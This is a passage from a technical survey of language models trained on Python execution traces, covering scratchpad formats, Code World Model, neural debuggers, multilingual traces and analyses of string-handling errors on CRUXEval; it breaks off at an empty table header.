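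The dynamic model has no access to earlier steps, so its single row must contain everything the next step depends on. Python does not store a loop's position among the program's variables, and in this example all the variables have the same values at the end of the second and third passes. Without the pass number, the model could not predict whether another item was left. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore added the position of every loop to the state.

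### Results on short functions and nested loops

All the models started from Llama 3.1 8B. Before any training on traces, it correctly predicted the complete state after the next line 10.6% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 96.3%, and the model trained on bytecode reached 98.8% for single instructions.

The researchers then tested whole runs on CRUXEval and on slightly fewer than 100 MBPP functions with nested loops. The step counts in the table are averages over the functions that each model solved:

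| Method | CRUXEval | Steps | Nested loops | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 49.3% | 1 | 47.3% | 1 |
| Full scratchpad | 78.7% | 10.8 lines | 64.5% | 58.2 lines |
| Compact scratchpad | 79.7% | 11.8 lines | 77.4% | 73.9 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 73.3% | 8.3 lines | 73.1% | 73.8 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by bytecode | 73.5% | 38.8 instructions | 78.5% | 351.3 instructions |

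Writing out the execution steps helped far more than the choice of trace format. On CRUXEval, the weakest trace format beat direct prediction by 24 points, while the trace formats differed from each other by at most about 6 points. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, scored 82% with written reasoning on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

The full scratchpad scored 78.7% here and 50.6% in *SemCoder*. The two experiments used different starting models, training data and text limits, so the lower score is weak evidence about the format.

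With the full scratchpad, 75.5% of runs had an entirely correct trace, and only about one correct answer in 25 followed a trace with a mistake. For the best model of Nye and colleagues, about one correct answer in eleven did. With the dynamic scratchpads, every correct answer came from a correct trace.

On CRUXEval's short runs, dynamic models, which discard their earlier steps, score about five points lower than models with a full scratchpad. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues think the main reason is that when a loop moves through a string, a dynamic model has to count from the beginning each time to find the right character, whereas a model with a full scratchpad can look up which character it used last.

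On nested loops, the full scratchpad did worse than the compact scratchpad and the bytecode model, whose scores differed by only about one function. The functions the full scratchpad solved were shorter on average, which suggests that it failed mainly on the longer ones.

Bytecode traces helped on nested loops because they split a line of arithmetic into simpler instructions. They made no difference on CRUXEval, where most mistakes involve picking out characters or calling a string operation. Such a call is a single instruction in bytecode too, so the finer trace cannot break it down.

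### From step accuracy to run accuracy

Let p be the probability that a model predicts one step correctly. If errors are independent, it completes a run of T steps without error with probability

pᵀ

For the line-by-line dynamic scratchpad, p is 0.963 and T is 8.3 on average. The formula gives 0.963^8.3 ≈ 0.73, and the model solved 73.3% of the functions. For bytecode, it gives 0.988^38.8 ≈ 0.63, but the model solved 73.5%.

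The bytecode errors must therefore cluster in certain runs. In 100 runs of 38.8 instructions, an error rate of 1.2% produces about 47 errors. Only about 27 runs failed, so each failed run would contain about 1.8 errors. If errors were independent, the average would be about 1.25. A likely cause is that a few operations are hard for the model and the rest are easy. A function that applies a difficult string operation in every pass of a loop gives the model many chances to fail, while most of the other instructions only move values around.

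The close match for lines is partly luck, because the prediction has two errors in opposite directions. The average of 8.3 steps leaves out the functions the model failed on, which were probably longer, so the true average would give a lower prediction. But the runs vary in length, and averaging pᵀ over them gives a higher figure than using their average length.

Step accuracy also depends on the kind of program. At 96.3% accuracy per line, a run of 73.8 lines would succeed only about 6% of the time, yet the line-by-line model solved 73.1% of the functions with nested loops. That requires about 99.6% accuracy per line. The steps in those loops are mostly arithmetic and comparisons on a few variables, which the model rarely gets wrong.

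### Runs of thousands of steps

To test much longer runs, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used three small functions:

- The Collatz function takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. It counts how many times it must do this to reach 1. Starting from 5, the numbers are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is 5.
- The binary counter adds 1 to a four-digit binary number n times, storing the digits in four true-or-false variables.
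- The Fibonacci function adds the last two numbers of a sequence to get the next one.

They tried the first two functions on nine values of n between 4 and 3,038, and Fibonacci on the five smallest of these, up to 103.

| Method | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
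| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

The full scratchpad failed on every value above 18, and the compact one on every value above 103, where a run takes hundreds or thousands of steps. With the dynamic scratchpad, the model ran the binary counter for n = 3,038 and correctly predicted 14,055 consecutive steps. To have even a 50% chance of doing that, a model must make fewer than one error in 20,000 steps. A growing scratchpad could not have held this run, because the 8,192-token limit allows less than one token per step.

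The dynamic scratchpad failed on 2,620 but succeeded on 3,038 in both the Collatz and binary counter tests, so its failures depend on more than length.

These programs are easy to follow for many steps because their states are small and the same few lines repeat. The binary counter returns to its starting state after every 16 additions, so its answer depends only on the remainder of n divided by 16. Direct prediction did not use this shortcut and was right only for n = 8. The Fibonacci result for n = 103 has 22 digits, and both the compact and the dynamic models computed it by repeated addition.

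### Skipping steps

Execution Tuning also trains versions of the dynamic scratchpad to predict the state up to ten steps ahead. In the loop above, such a model could go straight from the start of the first pass to the start of the third. At each point it makes a prediction for each of the ten distances and keeps the most probable one. That prediction is often more than one step ahead, which shortens the run.

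Skipping steps in the trace reduced the number of predictions but usually lowered accuracy. On CRUXEval, the line-level model needed 2.9 predictions per function instead of 8.3, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.8%. On Collatz, it still solved 8 of 9 values, with 39% of the steps. On the binary counter, it dropped from 8 correct values to 1.

To find out whether the errors came from the jumps themselves or from the choice between them, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added a search with an *oracle*, meaning access to the true states of the run. The search rejects any jump to a wrong state and uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the correct chain with the fewest jumps.

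| Test | Most probable jump | Search with oracle |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, by line | 60.8% in 2.9 steps | 70.3% in 1.8 steps |
| CRUXEval, by bytecode | 62.5% in 22.4 steps | 73.5% in 4.8 steps |
| Nested loops, by line | 43.0% in 15.4 steps | 59.1% in 7.8 steps |
| Nested loops, by bytecode | 65.6% in 139.8 steps | 88.2% in 35 steps |
| Collatz, by line | 8 of 9 in 106.1 steps | 9 of 9 in 32.3 steps |
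| Binary counter, by line | 1 of 9 in 6 steps | 9 of 9 in 410.7 steps |

The model often predicted a correct jump but picked a wrong one. On the binary counter, this was the only problem. The oracle scores are only upper bounds, because the oracle needs the true states, and anyone who has those doesn't need the prediction. The scores may also be too high because a lucky guess counts as much as a reliable prediction. On CRUXEval, even with the oracle, the line-level model that skips steps scored lower than the model that predicts one line at a time.

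### CRUXEval in 2026

*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser trace with a fixed rule for where to write the state. The model divides a program into blocks and records the variables after each one, treating an outermost loop as a single block. In one example, a program adds up the numbers from 0 to 999 in a loop and then doubles the total. A line-by-line trace would need about 2,000 steps, while the coarser trace records 499,500 after the loop and 999,000 after the doubling. The model can reason freely between these states, including with a formula.

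After fine-tuning on traces of this kind, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct block. With blocks of equal weight, the reward for the trace is

P = 2 × (correct blocks before the first mistake) / (all blocks)

In practice, blocks with more complicated logic count for more. A correct final answer earns 2 more points, but only if every block was correct. A model that makes its first mistake in the third of four blocks therefore gets 1 point out of 4, even if its final answer is correct.

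Trained this way, Alibaba's open Qwen model with 32 billion weights rose from 83.2% to 89.1% on CRUXEval output prediction, and one with 7 billion weights rose from 67.0% to 76.9%. Code World Model, which also has 32 billion weights, scored 79.7% in the same comparison. Across three benchmarks, the 7-billion-weight model's average share of blocks completed before the first mistake rose from 14.6% to 55.1%, and its average accuracy on final outputs reached 82.6%. At most 55.1% of its traces can have been entirely correct, so at least 33% of its correct answers came with a trace that the researchers scored as faulty.

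Models score much lower when they predict outputs without writing out the steps. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tested older models of about 7 billion weights this way on 200 of the CRUXEval functions, and the best, DeepSeek-Coder, predicted 45.5% of outputs correctly. The newest closed models probably score above 90% when they can reason first, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high on harder contest programs with short runs.

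CRUXEval has therefore become an easy test for models that write out their steps, and researchers have built harder ones. *Playing Psychic* (2026) chains two or three CRUXEval functions, so each one's output becomes the next one's input. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) sorts problems by complexity and finds that average success at output prediction falls from 72.3% on simple problems to 36.1% on complex ones. It concludes that CRUXEval problems inflate estimates of what models can do.

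### Little effect on writing code

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tested whether learning to trace programs makes a model better at writing them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a standard set of coding examples with a tenth of it replaced by execution data, and the model wrote no traces at test time.

| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding examples only | 56.7% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
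| With 10% compact traces | 58.5% | 53.0% | 67.5% |
| With 10% dynamic traces, by line | 53.7% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

HumanEval has 164 programming problems, so compact traces gained three problems and dynamic traces lost about five. The researchers saw no conclusive improvement. Similarly, the training by Qin and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting outputs by 16 points on average, but its scores at writing code by only 0.1.

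A model that predicts outputs can still help choose between programs. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem, then used CodeExecutor to predict what each would return on the example tests in the problem description. Ranking the solutions by these predictions raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12.5% to 17.9%. If the programs can be run, though, running the tests gives the same information without error.

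Armengol-Estapé and colleagues expect larger benefits in tasks that depend directly on a program's state, such as writing tests or using a debugger. Ni and colleagues measured an improvement in program repair, which supports this, although their model read real traces instead of predicting them.

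## Code World Model and neural debuggers

Execution Tuning added traces while fine-tuning a model that had already finished its main training, and the model wrote code about as well as before. Meta then tried far more traces at an earlier stage. *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Code World Model (CWM), an open language model with 32 billion weights. It was trained on runs of more than 120 million Python functions, about 400 times as many as in Execution Tuning, which several of the same researchers had developed.

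A *world model* predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. For a running program, the state is the values of its variables and the action is the line that runs. Language models usually learn code as they learn other text, by predicting what comes next. Copet and colleagues argue that this teaches a model what code looks like but not what it does. They expected that learning the effect of each line would make a model better at writing, testing and debugging programs.

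### Traces between pretraining and fine-tuning

CWM's training had four stages:

| Stage | Amount | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens | General text, about 30% of it code |
| Mid-training | 5 trillion tokens | 30% traces and recorded agent sessions, 40% other code, 30% pretraining data again |
| Fine-tuning | 100 billion tokens | Instructions and worked reasoning, with about 30% mid-training data again |
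| Reinforcement learning | – | Software repairs, contest problems and mathematics |

The traces come in the second stage, so the model has plenty of training left to use what it learned from them. Repeating some of the pretraining data was essential for maintaining the model's scores on standard tests. CodeExecutor also needed to keep its earlier data.

### Functions, contests, repositories and prose

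Most of the traces came from standalone Python functions that the researchers collected online. They generated inputs for these functions and recorded the runs much as in Execution Tuning.

They also had a Llama model write solutions to programming contest problems and kept 262,000, balanced between right and wrong answers. They ran these on the contests' test inputs and discarded any run with more than 10,000 line events or more than 1 megabyte of recorded data. These limits left only 33,000 programs and 70,000 traces, and meant that CWM trained on few very long runs.

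Functions in real software depend on other files and installed libraries, so tracing them requires a working copy of the whole project. The researchers built more than 35,000 such copies, partly with a language-model agent and partly by reusing the projects' automated build scripts. They traced the unit tests of more than 21,000 of them and added some older versions of the same projects. One test can pass through many nested calls, so they cut each recording into traces of single functions. When a function called another, they chose at random whether the trace followed the inner call or went straight to its result, so CWM was trained on both kinds of trace.

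The last source was prose explanations of recorded traces, written step by step by Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights. The researchers discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, which left 75 million for functions and 110,000 for contest programs. An explanation can skip the repetitive passes of a loop or point out why a step matters. But the researchers checked only the final output, so an explanation can also contain a false step, as the monologues in *SemCoder* did.

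### What the model reads and writes

A CWM trace begins with the source code, in which a comment marks the starting point. A series of *frames* follows, each containing an observation (the local variables just before a line runs) and an action (the line itself). Reserved special tokens separate the parts and mark each frame as entering a function, reaching a line, returning, or raising an error. Return and error frames contain a value instead of the local variables.

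This program finds the larger of two numbers:

```
def f(items):
    best = 0
    for x in items:
        best = max(best, x)
    return best

def main():  # << START_OF_TRACE
    return f([3, 7])
```

In simplified notation, its trace has twelve frames:

| Kind of frame | Variables or value | Line |
|---|---|---|
| enter | none | `def main():` |
| line | none | `return f([3, 7])` |
| enter | items=[3, 7] | `def f(items):` |
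| line | items=.. | `best = 0` |
| line | items=.., best=0 | `for x in items:` |
| line | items=.., best=.., x=3 | `best = max(best, x)` |
| line | items=.., best=3, x=.. | `for x in items:` |
| line | items=.., best=.., x=7 | `best = max(best, x)` |
| line | items=.., best=7, x=.. | `for x in items:` |
| line | items=.., best=.., x=.. | `return best` |
| return | 7 | `return best` |
| return | 7 | `return f([3, 7])` |

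Two dots replace a value that has not changed since the previous frame. Every frame names all the variables but gives only the new values, so the format falls between the full and compact scratchpads of Execution Tuning. To find the current value of `items`, the model has to look back to the third frame.

The trace grows with the length of the run. On CRUXEval, a frame's variables and line together average about 23 tokens, so CWM's window of 131,000 tokens could hold roughly 5,000 steps of a program that small. The dynamic scratchpad, which keeps only one copy of the state, completed 14,055 steps.

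The trace also omits global variables and any effects outside the program, such as changes to files. If a function depends on a global value that another function has changed, the recorded state does not include the change.

### Better at predicting outputs, no better at repairing software

To measure what each kind of data contributed, Copet and colleagues trained smaller models with 8 billion weights. The models shared 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 1 trillion tokens of mid-training with different mixtures of data. The researchers compared three additions:

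- pull requests, which are proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub;
- Python traces;
- 3 million sessions in which a language-model agent tried to repair software, including the commands it issued and the computer's responses.

One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from GitHub projects. For each report, the model has to change the project's code so that certain tests pass.

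| Added during mid-training | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by about 6, but the model with traces solved one fewer of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Adding the agent sessions hardly changed output prediction but raised the SWE-bench score by 3.7 points.

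The gain is large because most of the traced programs were standalone functions with a known input, much like CRUXEval's problems. Repairing a project involves finding the right file among many, working out what the issue report asks for, and changing code without breaking other parts. An agent can also run the tests, so it has less need to predict what the code will do.

The experiment doesn't show how much each format contributed, because the traces included the prose explanations. It also didn't test models after reinforcement learning, the stage where Copet and colleagues hoped traces would help most, because a model that already knows how programs behave could concentrate on learning which actions succeed. After reinforcement learning, the final CWM solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. That was a strong score for an open model of its size in 2025, but no version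 without traces went through the same training.

### A full trace or an explanation in prose

CWM can answer a CRUXEval question by writing a trace or by reasoning in prose. Copet and colleagues compared these methods with two ways of answering directly. In one, the model receives an ordinary question with worked examples. In the other, it receives the beginning of a trace followed by a return-frame token, so it must write the returned value immediately.

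| How the model answers | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| At once, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| At once, to an ordinary question | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| With a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| With reasoning in prose | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model was four points more accurate when it predicted traces than when it reasoned in prose. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers reached by reasoning in prose, and accuracy with prose rose 11 points while accuracy with traces hardly changed. The final gap of about 6.6 points in favor of prose may therefore reflect the training more than the formats. Rewarding correct intermediate states, as Qin and colleagues did, might have raised accuracy with traces as well.

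Traces remained cheaper. A full trace took 497 tokens on average, compared with 1,164 for the reasoning.

CWM scores lowest in both columns when it answers at once in the trace format. Many of its training examples stepped over a call and gave the call's result, but this was apparently not enough to make it good at skipping a whole function.

Copet and colleagues also compared the traces with recorded runs. When the model chose the most probable token at every step, 88.0% of its outputs were correct. On average, 96.9% of the states in a trace and 96.5% of its lines matched the recording exactly. An average trace has around 20 frames, so independent errors at these rates would affect most traces. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few of them. If all the wrong states were in the 12% of traces with a wrong output, about a quarter of the states in each of those traces would be wrong,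 as expected when an early mistake carries through the rest of the run. These averages do not show which operations cause the mistakes, a question that *Debugging code world models* (2026) examines independently.

Two CRUXEval examples show how the formats can fail differently. In one, the function receives the string "hosu" and the letter "o", and begins with this line:

```
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
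```

The letter "o" is at position 1, counting from 0. The length, 4, divided by 3 and rounded down is also 1, so `i` is 0. In a trace, CWM has to do all of this in a single step, and it wrote 1. It predicted the remaining lines correctly from that wrong value, which gave a return value of "osu" instead of "hosu". When it reasoned in prose, it worked out each part of the line separately and got the right answer.

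The other example changes a list while looping over it:

```
a = 0
for i in range(len(nums)):
    nums.insert(i, nums[a])
    a += 1
```

For the list 1, 3, −1, 1, −2, 6, every pass inserts another 1 near the front, so the result starts with seven 1s. The trace was correct, but the prose went wrong on the fourth pass, where CWM read the fourth item as 3 just after writing a list with 1 in that place.

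Copet and colleagues therefore suggest combining the formats. In an early prototype, they asked CWM to reason in prose and then write a trace to check its answer. They also found that CWM could trace a function without being given its code. When they imported a function from an invented library and stated a few of its results, CWM wrote a trace with lines that would produce those results. It may have learned this from training traces that left out the source code of outside libraries. Collecting the lines from such a trace gives a draft of the function.

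### Predicting whether a program stops

A finite recording of a run can show that a program stops, but not that it never will. To test whether CWM could judge termination anyway, Copet and colleagues built HaltEval-prelim from programs in two collections used to test verification software. A Llama model translated the programs from C into Python, and the researchers checked by hand that the known answers still held. The benchmark contains 115 programs that always stop and 115 that can run forever.

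The model had to either say that a program always stops or give an input on which it runs forever. For a program that can run forever, the researchers ran it on the model's input and accepted the answer if the program was still running after five seconds. A model that always answered "stops" would score 50%.

With full reasoning, CWM and Qwen3 with 32 billion weights both scored about 94% at predicting whether programs halt. CWM scored 37% and Qwen3 49% when answering immediately, and 55% and 68% with brief written steps. The results give no evidence that training on traces helped, and ordinary reasoning was enough for these programs. No method can correctly decide whether every program halts, but that doesn't make small examples hard. Copet and colleagues add that real software has hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for each one that doesn't, so accuracy on a test with equal numbers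 of each shows little about how well a model would find such faults in practice.

In a related test, models had to state how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. CWM scored higher than Qwen3 on time (41.3% against 39.0%) and lower on memory (12.3% against 15.1%).

### Following debugger commands

Programmers usually use a *debugger* rather than follow a run one line at a time. A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line, displays its variables and continues on command. Copet and colleagues made CWM imitate a debugger by controlling which kind of frame it wrote next, and used it to step through a program that counts the letter r in "strawberry". But CWM has no command for jumping to a distant line or working backwards.

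*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, from March 2026, adds debugger commands to the training data. The action in a neural debugger's trace is a command, whereas in a CWM trace it is the line of code that runs. The model must predict the state that the command leads to, including the variables, the current line and the kind of event.

The training data come from ordinary recordings. Because a recording notes every call and return, software can arrange its states as a *state tree*, in which the states of a function lie one level below the line that called it. Take this program:

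```
def double(n):
    return 2 * n

def f(a):
    b = double(a)
    return b + 1

def main():
    return f(5)
```

Its state tree looks like this, with indentation for depth:

```
0  enter   def main():
1  line    return f(5)
2      enter   def f(a):           a = 5
3      line    b = double(a)       a = 5
4          enter   def double(n):      n = 5
5          line    return 2 * n        n = 5
6          return  return 2 * n        value 10
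7      line    return b + 1        a = 5, b = 10
8      return  return b + 1        value 11
9  return  return f(5)         value 11
```

Each command is a rule for moving through the tree. Suppose the debugger is at state 3, where `f` is about to call `double`:

| Command | Rule | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Step into | Go to the very next state | 4 |
| Step over | Go to the next state at the same level, or one level up if there is none | 7 |
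| Step return | Go to the point where the current function returns | 8 |
| Breakpoint at `return 2 * n` | Go to the next time this line is about to run | 5 |
| Continue | Run to the end | normal exit |

After a "continue" command, the program can exit normally, exit with an error or never stop, and the model has to predict which. Running to a breakpoint on a line that will never run again has the same result as "continue", so the model has to predict the remaining execution path as well as the values of variables.

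Using only "step into" reproduces the recorded trace, as in CWM. "Step over" skips the states inside `double`, so the model must predict in one step that `b` becomes 10. Predicting state 8 directly from state 3 also requires doing the addition without writing down `b`. Long jumps therefore become direct prediction, without the advantages of the written trace that single steps produce.

The researchers took CWM's function and repository recordings and chose debugger commands for them at random. Half the time they chose among all the commands, and half the time only between "step into" and "step over", because jumps soon reach the end of a program. Each recording allows many sequences of commands, so this procedure could generate about 100 billion tokens from functions and 15 billion from repositories, including the backward versions.

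They fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight CWM on 50 billion tokens of this data and trained small models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch on 50 or 150 billion tokens. On held-out recordings, the large model predicted the next state exactly more than 90% of the time for steps into, over and out of functions and for breakpoints. The small model trained on 50 billion tokens was about 5 points behind on single steps and more than 15 behind on jumps. Training on 150 billion tokens narrowed both gaps considerably.

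The models made most of their mistakes on variable values and return values, and predicted the next line much more reliably, even after jumps. On code from repositories, the next line was also harder to predict, probably because the branching was more complicated.

### Jumping to the end of a function

CRUXEval tests the longest possible jump, from a function's input straight to its output. The researchers used two commands for this. With "step return", the model predicts the returned value. With "breakpoint", it predicts the variables at the return line, which include the answer. To predict inputs, the researchers started from the output and used a command that runs a function backwards to its arguments.

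| Model | Inputs | Outputs, step return | Outputs, breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion weights, 50 billion tokens | 40.7% | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8 billion weights, 150 billion tokens | 53.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned CWM, 32 billion weights | 66.5% | 77.9% | 83.2% |

CWM scored 58.1% when it had to write the returned value immediately, so training on debugger commands added almost 20 points. With a breakpoint, the neural debugger scored 83.2% while writing only one state, close to the 87.7% that CWM reached by writing out the full trace.

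The breakpoint score is partly due to a hint. The researchers took the prompt from a recorded run, so the command named the return line the function would reach. In a function with several return lines, this reveals which branch the program takes. Someone who doesn't know how the program behaves couldn't always supply this line, so the 77.9% with "step return" is the fairer measure of direct prediction.

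To test how jump length affects accuracy, the researchers revealed some of the intermediate states before asking for the last jump. Accuracy fell as the share of skipped states increased, and it fell faster for the small models. The drop was smaller when the models gave several answers and any correct one counted as a success. The researchers suggest using the model's uncertainty to decide when to jump and when to go step by step. In Execution Tuning, the most probable jump had often been wrong.

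### Running a program backwards

Working backwards means predicting an earlier state from a later one. To make training data, the researchers reverse the order of the states in the tree. A line that calls a function appears twice in the reversed tree, so the debugger can either step backwards into the function or skip over it. In the example above, a return value of 11 from `f` implies `b` was 10, and a result of 10 from `double` implies `n` was 5.

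Most programs are harder to reverse. If a function counts how often a letter appears in a word and returns 2, the word could be "berry" and the letter "r", but infinitely many other pairs fit. Ordinary reverse debuggers avoid this problem by replaying a recorded run. A neural debugger has no recorded run, so it learns a probability for each possible earlier state and can sample several, which could help generate test inputs that lead to a given result.

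The ambiguity also affects how predictions are scored. The fine-tuned CWM predicted the recorded input for 23.1% of the CRUXEval functions, but it predicted an input that produces the required output for 66.5%, which the researchers checked by running the function. About two-thirds of its valid answers therefore differed from the recorded input. For the small model trained on 150 billion tokens, the two figures were 17.7% and 53.6%. The backward results on the held-out recordings count only the recorded answer as correct, so for predicting a function's arguments they are useful for comparing models but underestimate how often the answers are valid.

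The researchers say a neural debugger could have two further advantages over an ordinary one. It could work on code that can't run, and it could start from any state without running the program up to that point. They tested accuracy only on programs that do run, because the correct states came from recorded runs, so the tests don't measure how well it handles code that can't run. They leave program repair to future work. Large objects remain a problem because the format writes every value as text, and some objects in real software are far too big for that.

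### Traces in fourteen languages

CWM and the neural debugger both rely on Python's built-in hook for recording a run. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) instead made traces for 14 languages by changing the programs. A language model rewrote 4 million source files so that each printed messages from 15 to 25 points in its code. Each message gives the kind of event, such as entering a function, taking a branch or changing a variable, along with its place in the code and the relevant values. Some messages appear only under conditions that are awkward to track, such as when a running total has grown by more than 500 since the last message.

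The model also wrote a script with several test inputs for each file. Gupta and colleagues ran every program three times and removed those that printed nothing or gave different results across runs. This left 1.3 million traces, totaling 7.4 billion tokens and covering 5,430 software libraries. The values are correct because they come from real runs, but the traces contain only the points that the rewriting model selected, so a model trained on them must infer everything that happens in between.

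Gupta and colleagues then used other files to build a test, TraceEval, with 1,050 programs in 14 languages. A model has to predict the printed trace, which can be up to 300 lines long, and is scored against the recorded one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without access to tools, reproduced 5.6% of the traces exactly. It scored 30.8% on a more lenient measure, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring lines. The scores are low partly because Gupta and colleagues kept the 75 programs in each language on which three other model versions had done worst, after removing those that none of them could handle. The exact-match score is also low because one wrong line makes a whole trace inexact.

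To see what the traces teach, they continued training a general model with 3 billion weights on different data:

| Training data | TraceEval overlap | CRUXEval outputs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens of raw code | 0.4% | 33.4% | 28.7% |
| 10 billion tokens of traces alone | 13.6% | 31.6% | 18.9% |
| 100 billion tokens, mixture without traces | 0.8% | 38.5% | 42.7% |
| 100 billion tokens, mixture with traces | 12.1% | 40.8% | 40.2% |

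Adding traces to the mixture made a large difference only on TraceEval. Part of that gain probably comes from learning the trace format, since a small model that has never seen it has little chance of matching it. Adding traces also raised CRUXEval output prediction by 2.3 points and lowered the HumanEval score by four problems out of 164, but neither change is large compared with chance variation between models.

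The effect on CRUXEval is less than a tenth of that in Meta's experiment. The two experiments differed greatly in the amount and form of their data. CWM's traces record every line of short Python functions, while CodeAlchemy's record selected events in programs from many languages. A model may need to see individual steps to learn to predict the result of a short function.

### Predicted tests in place of real ones

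Training software agents is one case in which real test runs require a lot of infrastructure. An agent needs an isolated copy of each project with all its libraries installed, and Meta needed an elaborate system to build tens of thousands of these copies. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the real environment with a learned model that predicts the results of commands and tests.

Contest programs are easier to run, but a model training by reinforcement learning can produce enormous numbers of them. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports training models on prose explanations of real program runs, then using reinforcement learning on output prediction. The models then simulated their own candidate solutions on test inputs and used the predicted outputs to choose among them, which raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5%. Liu and colleagues had similarly used CodeExecutor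 to rank another model's programs, but here the same model writes and checks the program. Trace training may therefore help with writing code even where the traces alone made no difference, as in Meta's experiment.

*World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses CWM to choose repairs for code that works but runs too slowly. In its system, WorldRepair, an agent proposes changes one after another and CWM simulates their effects and the test results, so only the promising changes need a real test run. The data are 12,847 real performance improvements from 1,847 Python projects. WorldRepair ranked the right patch first 77.8% of the time and reduced the resources needed to run tests by 72.1% compared with testing every candidate.

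The simulated test results agreed with the real ones 91.7% of the time. How informative this figure is depends on the share of patches that pass. If 90% of them did, a system that always predicted success would agree 90% of the time without simulating anything. The false discovery rate, which normally means the share of accepted patches that are wrong, was 4.9%. The paper concludes that simulation should reduce the number of real test runs but not replace them.

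Ranking performance fixes also requires judging speed, which CWM's traces do not record. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (2026) provides a way to evaluate such judgements, using 435 examples from SWE-bench Verified, each with tests that failed before a repair and passed after it. For each test, the researchers recorded whether it passed, its peak memory use and its running time, before and after the repair. They measured the time in a separate run without the recorder, which would have slowed the program.

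## Where trace-trained models fail: strings, long runs and altered language rules

Meta's tests in *CWM* showed that Code World Model's mistakes were concentrated in a few traces, but not which operations caused them. Babak Rahmani examined individual failures in *Debugging code world models*. He had the model write a full trace for each of the 800 CRUXEval functions and for 723 program-input pairs from HumanEval. The model got 85.0% of the CRUXEval outputs right, slightly below Meta's figure, and 91.4% of the HumanEval outputs.

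### Wrong answers by type of output

Strings, Python's name for pieces of text, caused most of the errors. The last column follows from the other two and the total of 114 wrong answers:

| CRUXEval output | Share of outputs | Share of wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 46.4% | 72.8% | about 22% |
| Whole number | 12.1% | 11.4% | about 13% |
| True or false | 6.1% | 3.5% | about 8% |
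| List | 24.6% | 8.8% | about 5% |
| Dictionary | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |

On HumanEval, strings made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, though there were only 32 wrong answers. These figures probably understate the difficulty with strings, because a function can process text and return another type. For example, one of the wrong integer answers came from a function that counts letters whose first and last positions in a word differ.

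The model's mistakes were often small. It wrote 61452 instead of 641524 when asked to reverse the digits of a number. In another case, it wrote "XQuery 2.2" when the program should have stripped the final 2.

### How tokens hide characters

Rahmani attributes these errors mainly to how text is divided into tokens. The usual method, *byte-pair encoding*, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs, beginning with pairs that are common in ordinary text. The same characters can therefore end up in different tokens, depending on the characters next to them.

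One CRUXEval function splits the string `a-.-.b` at each separator `-.`. The two separators are adjacent, so the correct result is `a`, an empty string and `b`. Code World Model predicted `a`, `-` and `b`.

| Text | Tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `-.` | `-.` | 14863 |
| `a-.-.b` | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` | 64, 12, 12898, 13, 65 |

By itself, the separator `-.` is a single token, number 14863. That token never appears inside the longer string, because the tokenizer joins the two middle characters first. To find the first separator, the model has to combine one token with the first half of the next. In a similar case, the model wrongly reported that the text " BaB " contains a capital B with a space on each side.

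A model can learn how its tokens are spelled, and this one got more than three-quarters of the string outputs right. But it must recall the spelling correctly every time, whereas an interpreter reads the characters directly.

### Nesting functions five deep

To separate the effect of strings from the effect of complicated code, Rahmani tested programs that only apply small functions one after another, such as f(g(h(x))). For each of seven kinds of data other than strings, including numbers, lists, sets and single letters, he tested ten programs of five nested functions. The model got all 70 right.

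For strings, he began with 25 functions, such as one that reverses the order of the words and one that alternates upper and lower case. He kept the 15 that the model could run correctly at least nine times out of ten when called alone. Their average accuracy was 95.3%. He then generated 100 random combinations at each depth. If every call in a nest were as reliable as a call on its own and errors were independent, accuracy would be 0.953 raised to the power of the depth:

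| Functions nested | Expected | Observed | Accuracy per call implied by the observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
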